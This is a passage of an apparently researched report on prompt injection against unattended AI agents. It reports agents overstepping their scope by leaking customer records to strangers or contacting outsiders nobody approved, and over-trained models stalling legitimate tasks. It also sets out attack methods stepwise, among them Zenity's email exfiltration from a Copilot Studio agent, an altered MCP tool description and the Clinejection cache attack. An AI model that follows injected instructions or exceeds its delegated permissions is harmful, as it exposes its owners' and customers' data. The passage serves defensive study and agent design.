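Most of this evidence concerns people who answer many routine requests. A defender of human approval can reply that a firm should ask rarely, and only about actions that matter. Anthropic partly agrees, and still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that serve a firm's customers). In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai lets the classifier handle all his own coding, but returns to manual review when Claude Code comments on a colleague's work on his behalf.

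When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is some evidence that people read plans and engage with larger decisions. The 39% is not a detection rate, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. However, the testers' 17% early in a session suggests that asking less often is not enough if the request looks like every other one.

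The bicycle firm could let its agent confirm orders freely but require a person's approval before it reads more than one customer's record or writes to an address that has not placed an order. Neither happens in a normal week, so a request for approval would stand out, and either could wait until morning. The UT Austin slides add that an approval should cover one action exactly as prepared, so that nobody can change the recipient after the owner has agreed. For similar reasons, Levi recommends that agents produce drafts. A person who reviews a draft can see what the agent is about to do in that run, which the person who wrote the configuration could not.

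Microsoft's *Workflow Automation* instead tells users of its Azure agent to start in Review mode and move to full automation once they trust the agent's judgement. This trial can reveal that an agent misunderstands its job, but it is much less likely to show how the agent will treat a hostile email that arrives six months later, when the reviews have stopped.

There is little direct evidence about rare approvals. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies that attacked agents and released their code, data or other materials. Most of the evidence concerned attacks through prompts, memory and tools, and less of it concerned threats that arise between agents and the people who use them. The testers' study covered only frequent prompts, so how well people judge one unusual request a month is still unknown.

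### The arithmetic of repetition

A standing permission applies to every run, so the earlier calculation for twenty emails can be extended to a whole year. Let $n$ be the number of runs in a year, $p$ the probability that a run meets hostile text and $q$ the probability that the agent then follows it. If the runs are independent, the probability of at least one success in a year is

$$P = 1 - (1 - pq)^n$$

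An hourly agent makes $24 \times 365 = 8{,}760$ runs a year. Assume that 1% of them meet hostile text and that the agent follows it 1% of the time. Each run then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, and

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{8760} \approx 0.58$$

So an agent that ignores 99% of hostile messages still has a 58% chance of following at least one within the year. All the inputs in this table are assumptions.

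| Runs a year | Runs that meet hostile text | Chance that the agent follows it | At least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,760 (hourly) | 1% | 1% | 58% |
| 17,520 (every 30 minutes) | 1% | 1% | 83% |
| 365 (daily) | 1% | 1% | 3.6% |
| 8,760 | 0.1% | 1% | 8.4% |
| 8,760 | 1% | 0.1% | 8.4% |
| 8,760 | 1% | 5% | 99% |

Measured values of $q$ vary enough to give yearly probabilities at opposite ends of the table. For Anthropic's August report, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against models available in July 2026. The attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the newest Claude models without extra safeguards, and 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its automatic reviewer switched on. With $p$ still assumed to be 1%, these rates give yearly probabilities of about 7.6% and more than 99%. Trajectory Labs had optimised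 the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published, so the comparison may already be out of date.

All 720 attempts failed against each of three Claude models running with Anthropic's classifier. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if the attempts were independent, $q$ could still be as high as about $3/720$, or 0.4%, at 95% confidence. At that upper limit, an hourly agent would have a 31% chance of at least one success in a year. The real uncertainty is larger because the 720 attempts repeated only 72 scenarios.

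The value of $p$ depends mainly on what the agent reads. An agent that summarises an internal database may almost never encounter hostile text, while one that reads a public mailbox will encounter whatever people send. An owner also cannot choose $p$ and $q$ separately, because crude attacks are common but rarely work, while carefully optimised ones are rarer but work more often. Combining the frequency of crude attacks with the success rate of optimised ones would exaggerate the risk.

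The independence assumption matters most when an agent rereads the same text. Under the original assumptions, the hourly agent reads hostile text about 88 times a year. Suppose those 88 readings involve only ten different messages, and that the agent either always follows a given message or never does. If it would follow 1% of such messages, the yearly probability is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%, instead of 58%.

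The same formula shows how much an approval step would help. If a reviewer stops a share $s$ of the harmful actions, $pq$ becomes $pq(1-s)$. If $s$ is 13.6%, the testers' refusal rate, the original 58% falls only to 53%. A human or automated reviewer that stopped 89% of the harmful actions would reduce it to about 9%.

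## Chains of trust from tool outputs to tool calls

Standing permission explains how the bicycle firm's agent was able to send its customer list to an outsider. It doesn't explain why a stranger's sentence had any influence over that permission, since nobody at the firm had agreed to let the author of the email direct the agent. The influence passed along a chain of trust, a sequence of parties and components in which each relies on the one before. Here the chain has four links:

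1. The firm trusts the agent to handle orders.
2. The agent relies on the mailbox reader to show what is in the mailbox.
3. The mailbox reader faithfully returns what other people wrote.
4. The program runs the model's tool calls with the firm's authority.

The leak can happen even when all four links are sound, because "trust" means something different in each. The firm trusts the agent's judgement, while the agent relies on the mailbox reader only for accuracy. An accurate copy of an email is no reason to follow its instructions, just as a firm that trusts the post office to deliver its letters doesn't pay every bill that arrives. The stranger's line could properly reach the email sender only if a fifth premise were true, that anyone who writes to the mailbox may direct the agent. Nobody asserted that premise, but the model reads the firm's instruction and the stranger's email in one sequence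 of tokens, so the system can behave as if somebody had asserted it.

Inspecting each link in the chain separately won't reveal the fault. A more accurate mailbox reader would still pass on the hostile line. In *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) describe the underlying problem as a mismatch between the permissions an owner fixes in advance and how far the agent can be trusted with them, which changes with everything it reads. The same permission to read email lets an agent summarise meeting notes or collect password-reset links.

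Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever break its permissions. They imagine an agent that performs a forbidden action only if some other program eventually stops. A perfect checker would have to predict whether any given program stops. This is the halting problem, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that it has no general solution. The result matters less in practice, because a program can refuse a forbidden call when the model emits it, without predicting anything. This would not have prevented the bicycle firm's leak, because the firm's permissions forbade neither of the calls behind it.

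### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program a confused deputy if it has legitimate authority and someone who lacks that authority leads it to use it for them. The name comes from Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), who tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output.
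2. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory. To allow this, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there.
3. The billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output.
4. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

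Hardy could not blame any single piece of code. The code that wrote debugging output wherever the user asked was correct at first, and became dangerous only when Tymshare added the permission for the statistics file. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would have stopped people who had good reason to write there. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to keep them apart.

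Tymshare first let the compiler state whose authority it was using for each file, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file instead of its name, so a user without access to the billing records could not have given it a capability for them.

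The bicycle firm's agent is in the same position as the compiler. The sender of the hostile email had no access to the customer list but could name it to an agent that did. The agent is harder to fix than the compiler. In the compiler, a user's text could affect only a file name, and a programmer could find the line of code that used it. An email can influence which tool the agent calls and every argument it passes, and no line of code corresponds to the decision to follow the email. If the firm made the model state whose authority was behind each call, the hostile email could influence that statement too, because it would be in the same context.

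### The same flaw without a language model

IFTTT ("If This Then That") connects apps and household devices through rules, each with a trigger and an action. In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (2017), Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues analysed 19,323 rules that users had published. They labelled every trigger and action by who could cause it, from "trusted" (only the user) to "untrusted" (anyone). A rule has an integrity violation if its trigger is less trusted than its action. One rule changed the user's phone wallpaper whenever somebody posted an image in a particular Reddit forum, so anyone with a Reddit account could choose the picture.

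The researchers also looked for secrecy violations, in which private information reaches a wider audience. They found at least one kind of violation in 49.9% of the rules, and an integrity violation in about a third. When they counted only rules that were unsafe under every setting, the total fell to 37.0%.

By these labels, the leak at the bicycle firm contains both kinds of violation, because an untrusted email triggered calls to trusted tools and private records reached an outsider. But the repair shop's genuine order is also an integrity violation, because an email that anyone could have sent changed a customer's record. The method finds every route by which a stranger can influence an action, including those the owner wants.

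Most such routes did little harm on IFTTT. In *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020) collected 732 rules from 28 people whom they found through home-automation forums. About 57% had a potential violation, but after considering each rule's context, the researchers judged that only 8.6% of all rules posed a serious integrity risk. This finding is less reassuring for agents, because a stranger who controls an IFTTT rule can trigger only the actions its author chose, such as changing the wallpaper. If the bicycle firm's agent follows a stranger's email, that stranger can reach all four of its tools.

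### Where a suggestion can enter

A tool output is only one of the places from which outside text can suggest an action to the model.

| Source of the suggestion | Who writes it | When the model reads it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | Anyone who can write to what the tool reads | After the tool call | The rest of the run, or of a longer session |
| Tool description | Whoever maintains the tool | At the start of every run | Until the maintainer changes it |
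| Installed skill | The skill's author | When a task seems to match the skill | Until the owner removes it |
| Message from another agent | The other agent's model | When the message arrives | The rest of the run, or of a longer session |

In June 2026, Microsoft described an attack through a tool description. In its scenario, a finance team builds an agent in Copilot Studio to help analysts with suppliers' invoices. The agent can use the firm's list of approved suppliers, Outlook, and an outside service that checks bank details. It reaches the outside service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The attack has four phases:

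1. A developer changes the outside tool's description. The name and the summary that people see stay the same, but the description now directs the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and add a summary of them to its request.
2. The agent picks up the new description automatically. In some configurations, a changed description needs no fresh approval.
3. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent gathers the invoices and sends the summary to the service as part of the check.
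4. The service returns a plausible answer and passes the invoice data to the attacker.

Every action was within the agent's permissions. The team had approved the service, the agent read the invoices with the analyst's access rights, and the data went to a server on the approved list. Microsoft places the weakness in the trust boundary between the systems, since no single system was at fault. The team's approval of one version of the tool had carried over to a later version that nobody at the firm had read. The agent sent the data as an argument to the altered tool, so the attack would have worked even if the agent could not send email.

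Microsoft describes this as a pattern and names no affected organisation, but it reports that such techniques appeared against a growing range of companies' agents in 2026. The scenario isn't zero-click, because an analyst's question started the run. If a timer started the same agent every night to check new invoices, the altered tool description would be in its context each time, with no analyst involved. A tool description is not strictly a tool output, but an outsider's text would still have specified the action. Microsoft advises firms to review a changed tool description as strictly as a change to the agent's system prompt.

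Messages from other agents lengthen the chain. An agent may have good reason to rely on another agent, but the other agent's model wrote its message after reading other people's text. Shi and colleagues warn that a faulty or hostile result can spread from agent to agent. In a simple version of this problem on IFTTT, one rule's action triggered another rule. Surbatovich and colleagues estimated that a person with 30 rules would, on average, have at least two linked this way.

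*ConVerse*, a 2026 benchmark, tests agents with malicious requests inside otherwise plausible conversations with other agents. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) reports that the highest success rates in the benchmark were 88% for attacks on privacy and 60% for attacks on security.

### An audit of installed skills

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with code, that an owner installs so that an agent can do a particular kind of task. The agent can then load it in any later task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, audited 11 open-source agents, including OpenClaw, Hermes and Cline. Their September 2026 study worked as follows:

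1. A program searched each agent's source code for paths from a skill's text to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or writing a file. It found 1,566 paths.
2. For each path, a language model wrote a plausible skill, and the program added a unique marker to it.
3. The program installed the skill, ran the agent in a fresh session and recorded any sensitive operations. If the marker did not reach the target operation, the language model revised the skill for another attempt.
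4. The researchers counted a vulnerability only if the marker appeared in the operation's arguments, the run had followed the predicted path, and separate evidence confirmed a harmful effect, such as a change to a test file.

They verified 104 vulnerabilities, about one for every fifteen paths. Of these vulnerabilities, 49 let the skill's author run commands on the owner's machine, 27 exposed files, and 22 allowed changes to files. OpenClaw had the most, with 24.

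After running the main tests with permissive settings, the researchers repeated them with the strictest approval settings that still let each agent run unattended. Eight of the agents had configurable approval layers. These eight accounted for 89 of the vulnerabilities, of which 31 (35%) remained exploitable. Sometimes the agent's code reached the operation through a path that skipped the approval settings, and sometimes the settings did not cover that kind of operation. Approval fatigue did not cause these failures, because the agents never asked anyone for approval.

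Some agents relaxed their checks for skills. OpenClaw has a setting that automatically trusts programs bundled with an installed skill, and Qwen Code lets a skill list tools that can run without a permission prompt. No agent in the audit could determine whether the arguments of a tool call came from a skill or from the user.

When the researchers gave the agents the same text as an ordinary user message, only 33 of the 104 attacks still worked. In OpenClaw, 1 of 24 did. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to agents presenting skills to the model as the procedure to follow for the current task. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had selected these 104 attacks for having already worked once as skills. Agents behave somewhat differently from run to run, so some of the attacks would probably have failed on a second attempt as skills too. For the same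 reason, the approval settings may not have caused all 58 failures that occurred under them, although the researchers did see explicit blocks in some cases.

Whether these attacks exceeded the user's authority is also debatable. In the researchers' main example, the user asks the agent to use the skill and follow its instructions. A sceptic could compare installing a skill to installing software, which can also run commands. Wang and colleagues regard the agent as a confused deputy, because the user delegated a task and a stranger chose the command. Their view is more persuasive when the command is unrelated to the skill's stated purpose. The audit also ran every agent on the same model, deepseek-v4-flash, which made the agents easier to compare, but a different model might have followed fewer of the skills.

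The researchers also tested 633 real skills from public collections and official repositories. In 25.1% of 2,963 test runs, text from a skill followed one of the vulnerable paths. Many skills exist to make an agent run commands, so this doesn't mean the skills were malicious. But small edits turned 15 of them into working attacks. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found 157 malicious skills in circulation.

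### How often models follow injected text

A suggestion causes harm only if the model acts on it. The measured rates at which models do this for 2026 range from zero to nearly 100%, largely because attackers' opportunities differed greatly between tests.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models. The agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer in 41 scenarios. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, and every model was vulnerable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes OpenAI's own tests of three versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment and in a graphical interface, and compared how often at least one of many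 attempts succeeded in each (VentureBeat, February 2026).

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave the attacker the most help. They targeted an email assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. An attacking model wrote an email that misrepresented what the user had authorised, then revised it after receiving feedback on each failure, with up to 45 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. The researchers then tried the best emails, unchanged, on other models.

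| Test | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, competition | Claude Opus 4.5 (lowest) | 0.5% of attempts |
| Dziemian and colleagues, competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro (highest) | 8.5% of attempts |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% of attempts |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% of attempts |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% of attempts |
| Anthropic, coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% in 200 attempts |
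| Anthropic, graphical interface, no safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Anthropic, graphical interface, with safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, emails before revision | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67% of scenarios |
| Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, revised emails | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% of scenarios |
| Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, same emails reused | GPT-5.4 | 63.3% of scenarios |
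| Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, same emails reused | Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% of scenarios |

An attack's success depends on the channel it arrives through as well as on the model. According to TechRepublic, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user's own message tries to override the rules. The direct and indirect tests necessarily used different attacks, but the gap in failure rates is large enough to suggest that developers have had much more success with hostile users than with hostile tool outputs. Defenses against hostile tool outputs are also still improving. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark of indirect injection.

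On the graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts included at least one success 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, 200 of them would almost certainly have included a success. The attacks must therefore have kept failing in some situations however often the testers tried.

Sonnet 4.6 resisted almost every attack until the attacker could learn from failed attempts, and then it resisted almost none. A stranger writing to a scheduled agent usually gets less feedback than the attacking model did, but the bicycle firm's agent answers its email, so a patient attacker could learn something from the replies. An attack counted as successful if the assistant tried to send any email at all, so the 96.7% figure does not estimate how often Sonnet would hand over a customer list.

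Some attacks carry over to other models better than others. Hofer and colleagues found that text they had optimised against small open models did not work on GPT-5. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 successful attacks on the open model Qwen, none of which worked on a closed model. But the emails written against Sonnet worked on several competitors, probably because they relied more on a false account of what the user wanted, which any model would struggle to check, than on the peculiarities of Sonnet.

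### The cost of ignoring instructions in tool outputs

Agents that ignore every instruction in a tool output, as one proposed remedy would have them do, can fail to complete legitimate tasks. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to change a password, which requires a verification code that the agent can retrieve with its tools. An ordinary model fetched the code and finished the job. Although the user had told it to complete the task alone, a model trained against injection stopped and asked the user for the code, a request nobody would have answered in an unattended run.

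Dhouib and colleagues trace this failure to one-sided training. Many training examples teach the model not to follow hostile text in tool outputs, but few teach it to follow a legitimate step from the same source, so it can learn to distrust both.

They measured how defenses affect task completion on Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google, with two benchmarks. AgentDojo provides the simulated settings that Hofer and colleagues used. AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks, in which outside content can contain instructions that the agent must follow. The table compares the undefended model with a filter (PromptGuard 2), an earlier training method (SecAlign++) and the researchers' own method (RAISED). The completion rates are for tasks without an attack.

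| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 84.5% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 37.9% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

SecAlign++ stopped nearly all the attacks, but on AgentDyn the model also lost about a quarter of the tasks it could previously complete. The effect on task completion varies by model and task. SecAlign++ slightly improved another model, Nemotron, on AgentDojo, and it raised Gemma's score on a separate test of workplace tasks. When an attack was present on AgentDojo, the filter cut the share of tasks that Gemma completed from 64.0% to 42.9%, although it looks harmless in the table.

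RAISED avoids most of this cost by using the original model as its own teacher. A frozen copy of the model invents tasks, solves them and writes hostile text to insert in the tool outputs. Many of the tasks require the agent to act on legitimate guidance from a tool. A second copy, the student, then learns to respond as the frozen copy did before the hostile text was there. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big)$$

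where $q_i$ is the frozen copy's probability distribution for the next token given the clean text, $p_\theta$ is the student's, and $h'_i$ is what the student reads, either the same clean text or a version with the hostile text added. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's distribution departs from the frozen copy's. Legitimate guidance appears in both versions, so the student still learns to act on it.

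Dhouib and colleagues tested RAISED only against static attacks, which aren't adapted to the defended model. Sonnet's collapse from near-total resistance shows how much adaptation can change the result.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a different drawback in SecAlign-70B, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injection. They asked both SecAlign-70B and the original Llama to summarise emails, some of which falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to reply. The original sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of these emails, and SecAlign-70B to 88.2%. In a separate test with 4,300 human-written injections, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign-70B reported only 54.6% of the injections as suspicious, against 89.8% for the original. An owner who is asleep during the run depends on such reports to learn of an attack.

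### Will agents always be vulnerable?

In May 2026, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued that no amount of training can remove the trade-off entirely. Suppose an email asks an agent to pay a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. In one possible world the approval is real, and in another the sender made it up. If the agent can't check, it observes exactly the same thing in both worlds and must pay with the same probability, $p$. It then makes two kinds of error:

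$$\Pr(\text{pays a false claim}) + \Pr(\text{refuses a true claim}) = p + (1 - p) = 1$$

Any change that makes the agent less likely to pay the fraudster makes it equally less likely to pay the honest employee. This is true however capable the model is, because it lacks the information needed to tell them apart.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian concede that their proof doesn't show such pairs of worlds always exist. Whether they do depends on what the agent can verify. If it can look up the approval in the firm's own records, the two worlds look different and it can decide correctly in both. They reply that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of claims, while each verification method covers only some of them. The agent could also ask its owner, but in an unattended run it would have to postpone the action.

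RAISED partly answers the argument by showing that much of the lost usefulness came from the training methods and was avoidable. It does not refute the argument, because its tests used static attacks, where the model had a chance to tell hostile text from the user's task.

A better reply is that many harmful actions are wrong regardless of the facts. Nothing a customer could truthfully write would make it right for the bicycle firm's agent to send the whole customer list to an outsider. In the authorisation notation, that action is outside $P(T_u, O)$ whatever $O$ contains, so a rule against it blocks no legitimate work. The trade-off remains when the owner lets an action depend on outsiders' claims, such as paying a refund on the sender's word. The owner can then add a way to check the claim, limit the amount or leave the decision to a person. On this view, the argument shows a limit on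 how much an owner can safely delegate without verification. That limit is a real loss for anyone who wants an agent to handle everything that arrives, but it matters much less to a firm that only wants its orders processed.

Two of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own experiments, neither involving an attack, support this reply. In the first, an agent received requests outside the scope of its task. Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of them when it had no earlier exchanges to learn from, and 7.0% after a series of ordinary requests had shown what its job was. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. A timer usually starts an agent with a fresh context, so the standing instruction has to state the limits that the agent could otherwise infer from earlier exchanges.

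In the second experiment, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a permitted internal task and to send an outsider a message that nobody had approved. The agent had been told what it was allowed to do, but its instructions did not mention outside messages. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the researchers added a sentence requiring sign-off for external communication, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 stopped contacting the outsider, but GPT-5.2 still did in 12% of scenarios. An owner who can't accept that rate needs to put the rule in the program that runs the tool calls, which can block an unapproved message even if the model tries to send it.

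## Cases in which a stranger's message set off the agent

The bicycle firm is invented, but in early 2025 researchers at the security company Zenity got much the same result from a commercial product. A year later, a stranger's message to an AI agent was probably the first step in an attack that reached users of Cline, an open-source coding agent. In both cases the message started the run, so the attacker did not have to wait for a scheduled one.

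### A customer-service agent in Copilot Studio

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a replica of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Microsoft had presented the original as an example on its YouTube channel. Zenity's replica was designed to take customers' emailed requests, fill in missing details and forward each one to the right representative. For this it had a knowledge file about the staff responsible for each account and a tool that read customer records in Salesforce.

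Any email that reached the inbox started a run. The researchers attacked in three steps:

1. They got the agent to email them the names of its knowledge files and tools.
2. They sent an email that asked for the knowledge file by name. The agent replied with the whole file, about ten rows. Zenity estimates that one email could extract about 100 rows from a larger file.
3. They sent another email that referred to the Salesforce tool. The agent replied with dozens of complete customer records, as many as fitted in one message.

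The attacker needed no account at the firm and no access to Salesforce, because the agent read the records and sent them with its owner's permissions. Neither reply was part of the agent's job, which was to forward requests to colleagues. Both replies went to the attacker, so a real owner would probably have discovered the leak only by checking the agent's sent mail or logs.

In the first step, the researchers learned from the agent's email replies exactly which file and which tool to ask for, as an attacker could.

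Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft acknowledged the report a week later, confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April, 62 days after the report. On 25 April Zenity found that its emails no longer worked. On 28 April Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity a bounty of $8,000.

Microsoft did not explain the fix. Zenity concluded from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier that recognised the researchers' text. Zenity considers this inadequate because an attacker can make the same request in another language or tone, or hide it in a message about something harmless. It compares the fix to blocking one sample of a piece of malware. Zenity sells security products for agents, and its account includes no example of a reworded email that got past the fix. Its objection is still strong, because the EchoLeak researchers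 had evaded a different Microsoft classifier just by changing their wording.

Zenity advises listing the addresses that may trigger an agent. That would suit an agent that serves colleagues, but a customer-service agent that ignores unknown senders cannot help new customers. Limiting whom the replica could email would have interfered less with its work. Its job was to forward requests to the firm's staff, so a rule against sending customer records to any other address would have stopped the larger leak, however the attacker worded the email. Microsoft has since added a way to check an agent's tool calls while it runs.

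The test proved that an agent configured this way would give its data to a stranger. Zenity attacked only its own replica, so the test is not evidence that anyone took data from McKinsey or any other real firm.

### Cline's triage agent

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone can open an issue (a public bug report or request). On 21 December 2025 they added an agent, built on Claude Code, to read each new issue and write a first response. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) showed that the agent was vulnerable because any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, the issue's title went straight into its prompt, and it could run shell commands.

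According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the triage agent could read the code on GitHub and write to issues, but it could not change the code or access the credentials for publishing new versions. However, it shared a cache with Cline's nightly release job, which held those credentials. GitHub runs automated jobs on temporary machines, and a cache stores files so that later jobs don't have to download them again. Anyone who could run code through the agent could therefore tamper with files that the release job would load, which gave them a way to reach the credentials.

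The release job was itself scheduled to run at about 2 a.m. UTC. It contained no language model, so text instructions could not have manipulated it, but it reused stored files by design. The attack route therefore involved two confused deputies. The agent could use its authority to run commands for a stranger, and the release job could then use its authority to publish for whoever had last altered the cache.

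Khan reported the problem on 1 January through GitHub's private channel and by email, and tried to reach Cline three more times over the next five weeks. When no one dealt with the problem, Khan published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. However, the company deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which developers install Cline's command-line tool, and left the exposed one active.

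On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of the tool. Cline withdrew it after about eight hours. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, puts the number of downloads at about 4,000.

### How the attacker got the token

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used an AI investigation tool to reconstruct the attack from public archives of GitHub activity. On 28 January, twelve days before Khan published, an unknown account opened an issue with a hostile title, then closed it about five minutes later and changed the title. Bargury thinks the account's owner found the method in a publicly visible copy of Cline's code on which Khan had tested the attack.

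The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger could make the triage agent run code | It worked in all of Khan's attempts on the copy, and Cline confirms the flaw | Established |
| Someone tried this on Cline's own repository | The archived issue of 28 January | Established |
| The agent followed the hostile title | The timing of later events | Inferred |
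| Someone tampered with the shared cache | Unusual failures in the nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February | Very likely |
| The nightly job exposed the npm token | The cache failures, and the later use of the token | Inferred |
| Someone used the token to publish a package | Cline's investigation and the npm release | Established |

The nightly failures left a trace typical of a cache-tampering tool that Khan had published earlier. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working credentials for Cline's releases. These events fit together well, and any other explanation would require a second way into the same cache within a few days of the hostile issue.

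Bargury has high confidence in this account. Khan called the triage agent the most obvious way in but said it was unclear whether the attacker had used it. Cline's post-mortem describes what an attacker "could" do, starting with the triage agent, and states as fact only that a third party used the token. None of the three accounts includes a log of the agent's run on 28 January, which would show whether it followed the instructions in the title.

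Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. By then Cline had removed the agent, and only the token still worked. If Bargury is right, the agent's part in the attack ended almost three weeks before any user was affected.

The attacker's motive is uncertain. The same account had tested a different attack the day before on a New Relic repository, which Bargury believes the company had set up for bug hunters. Bargury therefore thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter who went too far.

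### The harm to Cline's users

The only change in the unauthorised package was that it also installed the OpenClaw agent on the user's machine. Cline calls this harmless because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and reports that nobody gained access to user data. Likhith considers OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install secretly, since it runs permanently in the background and can execute commands and read stored credentials. Likhith also cites a critical flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the package fetched the latest version, which should already have included the fix. There is no evidence that anyone used the agent against the users.

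The 4,000 downloads are not a count of victims, because automated build systems probably made some of them. The attack also doesn't seem to have raised downloads above their usual level. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes a report by the security company Socket that gives Cline's usual traffic as around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours.

Snyk reports that the official advisory rates the incident as low severity, and Bargury objects that such a breach is of the most serious kind. The rating suits what the package did, while Bargury's objection concerns the much greater harm the attacker could have done. Khan found that the nightly credentials could also be used to publish Cline's extension for code editors, which had about five million installations. Cline replaced the extension's credentials on 9 February and found no unauthorised releases.

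Cline could have noticed the problem from Khan's messages, a hostile title on a public page or strange failures in its nightly job. When Khan passed on the anonymous email, Cline replied that it had revoked every exposed token. It had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens but omitted the exposed one. StepSecurity, for which Likhith was writing, flagged the unauthorised package 14 minutes after its release because someone had published it by hand instead of through Cline's usual automated process. None of these warnings came from monitoring the agent's tool calls.

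The bicycle firm's agent needed every tool that the attacker used, but Cline's agent did not need a shell to answer bug reports. Khan recommended removing the shell, and Cline removed its triage agents altogether. Cline says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access. It also stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular automated run.

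### Do these cases meet the three conditions?

Both cases meet the first two conditions, because nobody entitled to direct either agent started the run, and nobody approved the actions. The third condition, on tool outputs, is less clear. Neither owner had asked for the action, but the hostile text did not come from a tool the model had called. Copilot Studio delivered the email to the agent as a message, and Cline's workflow inserted the issue's title into the opening prompt.

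It makes sense to count trigger data as a tool output because software fetched it from outside and the owner did not write it. SearchLeak's text, by contrast, arrived as the victim's own request. Also, if trigger data did not count, the same email would oddly be part of a zero-click incident when a timer started the agent and it then opened its mailbox, but not when the email itself started the agent.

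How the text reaches the agent may affect the risk. Cline's workflow put the title a stranger had written into the task itself, without even the imperfect marker that identifies tool output.

On this reading, Zenity's attack demonstrated zero-click actions. The Cline case was a zero-click incident if, as seems likely, the agent ran the attacker's code on 28 January. A person, not an agent, published the package on 17 February using a stolen token.

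### Agents started by a timer

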